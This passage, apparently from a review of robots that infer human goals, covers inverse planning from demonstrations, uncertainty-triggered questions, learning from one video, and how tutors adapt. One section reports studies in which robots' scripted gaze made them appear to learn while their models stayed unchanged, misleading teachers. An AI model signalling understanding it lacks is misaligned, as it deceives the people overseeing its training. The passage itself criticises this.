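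In their main example, a person puts utensils into a pot, upright and in order of size. The robot sees three demonstrations but gets no description in words. If it finds the right program, it can apply that program to other utensils in another kitchen, where the necessary movements may be quite different.

The robot reconstructs the demonstration in three dimensions as a set of objects and their relations, such as one being in or on another. The pretrained model proposes several programs, and a planner scores each by how sensible the tutor's behaviour would be if that program were the intention. The model uses the scores to propose better programs, and the cycle repeats.

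This is inverse planning with two levels of choice. A tutor with intention E first chooses a plan π, such as picking up the spatula before the brush, and then carries it out with a particular movement τ. Starting from scene s, the likelihood is

P(τ | s, E) = Σ_π P(τ | π, E, s) × P(π | E, s)

Zandonati and colleagues apply a form of the Boltzmann rule at each level, so the robot can recognise a good plan even when the tutor carries it out clumsily. Computing this exactly would take far too long, so the robot uses a faster approximation.

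The score also favours programs that explain why the tutor chose one action over others. For example, a tutor might stack three blocks with the largest at the bottom and the smallest on top. If she only wanted a stack, she would use this order one time in six. If she wanted the blocks in order of size, she would always use it. Even if the robot initially treated a plain stack as 20 times as probable, the probability it assigns to the order mattering would rise to 0.23 after one such demonstration, 0.64 after two and 0.92 after three.

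On a real Franka robot arm, the method raised the success rate in new scenes by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and by 28 with three. The baselines were systems in which a pretrained model plans directly from the demonstrations, with no planner to check whether its interpretation explains them. This is good evidence that inverse planning helps even when a capable model is available to guess the goal.

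Nobody scored the robot's attempts, judged them or confirmed its guesses, which makes *Rational Inverse Reasoning* a much richer case of the strong version than moving toys across a table. But the planner already had the skills to pick up, move and place objects, and Zandonati and colleagues state that the robot learns no new motor skills. The pretrained model also contains much knowledge about what people usually want. Companies commonly refine such models with human ratings, so some evaluative feedback may have shaped the robot's guesses before the tutor began teaching, although none of that feedback concerned her task.

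### Asking while the task is under way

A robot that helps someone cook has to act before it can see the finished dish. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, which infers a person's goal from both what she does and what she says. In the paper's example, she asks for a quick Italian dinner and boils some water. The robot judges pasta more likely than rice and fetches the pasta. Several pasta dishes are still possible, so it asks whether she wants red or white sauce.

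A large language model lists dishes that fit a person's words and actions, scores them, and adds or removes dishes as the person continues. The robot then searches a few moves ahead, considering both its own actions and the person's, for the next action that would best help make the likely dishes.

It asks a question only when its uncertainty justifies the interruption. Ghose and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all the dishes are equally probable. With n possible dishes, the robot asks if

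−Σ_g P(g) ln P(g) > C(t) × ln n

The interruption cost C(t) is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks a question when its entropy, as a share of the maximum possible value ln n, exceeds this cost. With two equally likely dishes, that share is 1. At odds of nine to one, it is 0.47. If the cost is 0.6, the robot asks in the first case and keeps working in the second. It chooses the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most.

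BALI was tested mainly in simulated cooking, with a proof of concept in the real world. It made significantly fewer mistakes than methods that used only language or only actions, and than an earlier method based on dialogue. The comparison with the dialogue method matters most, because a robot can identify a goal by asking questions alone.

BALI is evidence for the weak version, because the person's answers still provide confirmation. It also suggests there is little reason to insist on the strong version in a kitchen, where one short question can stop the robot from making the wrong sauce.

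### One video of a person

Three systems from the second half of 2026 learn from a single video of someone doing a task. The first, *HOST* (2026), trains on human videos of many tasks and recordings of robots achieving the same goals. It can then follow one video of an unfamiliar task without further training. It works out which stage of the video the robot has reached, predicts what the robot's camera should see next and derives the actions that would produce that view.

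Rao and colleagues' maze learner similarly worked through the states it remembered from its teacher. Neither system needs a reward to move from one stage to the next. But a robot can follow the stages of a video without knowing why the tutor went through them. If she moved a cup out of her way, the robot might move a cup too, even with nothing behind it. HOST's training also contained indirect information about success, because its robot recordings showed completed tasks.

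*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot that had to pick up a red towel in one task and a notebook in another. With a video of a person doing the task, the robot succeeded in two of three trials on each task. Without the video, it failed all six. If the video made no difference, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 6% of the time, so the video probably helped. However, the robot received the same instruction in both conditions and already knew what to pick up, so any help from the video must have been with how to pick it up.

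The model never managed the harder task of removing and reinserting a plug after only watching a video of a robot doing it, but it succeeded in two of three trials when it also received the robot's recorded actions. In all three trials of the test closest to inferring an intention, the model picked up the fruit that a person pointed to.

The most ambitious demonstration is in *ATLAS* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2026). After one human video and no robot demonstrations, a humanoid robot walked down an outdoor staircase and came back up with a bag of chips. It missed on its first grasp, then tried again on the spot and succeeded, learning during the task. Here too, a written prompt had named the bag.

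These robots learn skills from human behaviour much faster than DECSTR did through practice. They provide less evidence about inferring intentions, because in the last two systems people stated most of their intention in a sentence. A tutor who can say "bring me the chips" has little need for a robot that infers the request. Inference is more useful for requirements she would not think to state, such as keeping the utensils upright.

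### When tutor and robot adapt to each other

Unlike a video, a tutor in the room responds to what the robot does. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. They sorted the studies by how often the robot updated what it knew (never, once at the end, after each attempt, or continuously). They also recorded how often the robot would have seemed to the teacher to be learning.

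In three of the studies, the robot learned nothing from the session, but its gaze or scripted reactions made it appear to be learning. Teachers responded by exaggerating their movements and changing their timing. Sigaud and colleagues cite one of these studies, by Vollmer and colleagues (2014), as evidence that a robot's signals can make training more efficient. According to Dallas and colleagues, however, the robot's internal model did not change during the teaching. The robot therefore did not benefit from the better lesson that its signals produced.

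Teachers also adapt when the robot gives them too little information. In one study, people who gave all their demonstrations before the robot learned anything tended to repeat themselves. They also reported a higher mental workload than people whose robot learned along the way and asked for particular demonstrations. In another study, when the robot simply moved to a new position between demonstrations, its teachers cared more about showing it varied examples, and it performed better. Teaching can also change the teacher's own understanding. In a third study, novices discovered how their task was structured while they taught it.

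Inverse planning can go wrong if it ignores what the tutor thinks the robot has understood. Suppose a tutor who cares where the red block goes would normally repeat that step 80% of the time, and one who doesn't care would repeat it 20% of the time. The robot looks at the red block at the right moment, and the tutor takes this as a sign of understanding and doesn't repeat the step. Starting from even odds, the robot would infer only a 20% chance that she cares. If it knew that its glance had lowered a caring tutor's chance of repeating the step from 80% to 30%, it would instead infer a 47% chance, barely different from the 50% it started with.

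The robot could therefore mislead itself by appearing to understand. Dallas and colleagues advise designers to match a robot's signals to what it is learning, unless they mean to mislead the teacher. Their evidence is preliminary. They took the studies from the reference list of one earlier article, do not present the work as a systematic review, and base several conclusions on one or two experiments. They found no robot that learned at every moment through teaching alone, so these studies don't show how people would teach one.

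### Which routes were open?

The table compares systems that had to work out at least part of a person's goal, and leaves out those that received the goal in an instruction. It also includes Pepper, which learned from star ratings; the simulated Fetch robots, whose tutor confirmed their guesses; and the assembly robot that tracked a person's intentions. "Inferred reward" includes any score the robot computes from its estimate of the goal, even if it uses the score only for planning.

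| System | External reward | Evaluative feedback | Confirmation | Inferred reward | Supplied in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, simulated maze | No | No | No | Chance of reaching the tutor's next state | Three goals, five moves, paths sorted by goal |
| Chung and colleagues, simulated gaze | No | No | No | Accuracy of its predicted gaze | Conversion between viewpoints |
| Chung and colleagues, robot arm | No | No | No | Chance of moving the toy to the inferred place | Three locations, six actions |
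| Agent that follows its tutor's gaze | Yes, except in the reward-free version | No | No | No, only built-in drives | The two drives and their weights |
| Zandonati and colleagues, robot arm | No | No | No | Whether a plan satisfies the inferred program | Pretrained model, planner, basic movements |
| Ghose and colleagues, cooking | No | No | Answers to questions | How well an action serves the likely dishes | Language model, cooking actions, the person's stated preferences |
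| *HOST*, new task from a video | No | No | No | No, it follows the video's stages | Training on successful robot recordings |
| Pepper, ball and cup | No | Stars for every attempt | No | No | A starting movement |
| Simulated Fetch robots | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, since the learner's guess sets the goal that the environment scores | The facts that define a goal |
| Assembly robot | No | The person corrects failed connections | The person grips the arm | No | Intentions, locations, pushing skill |
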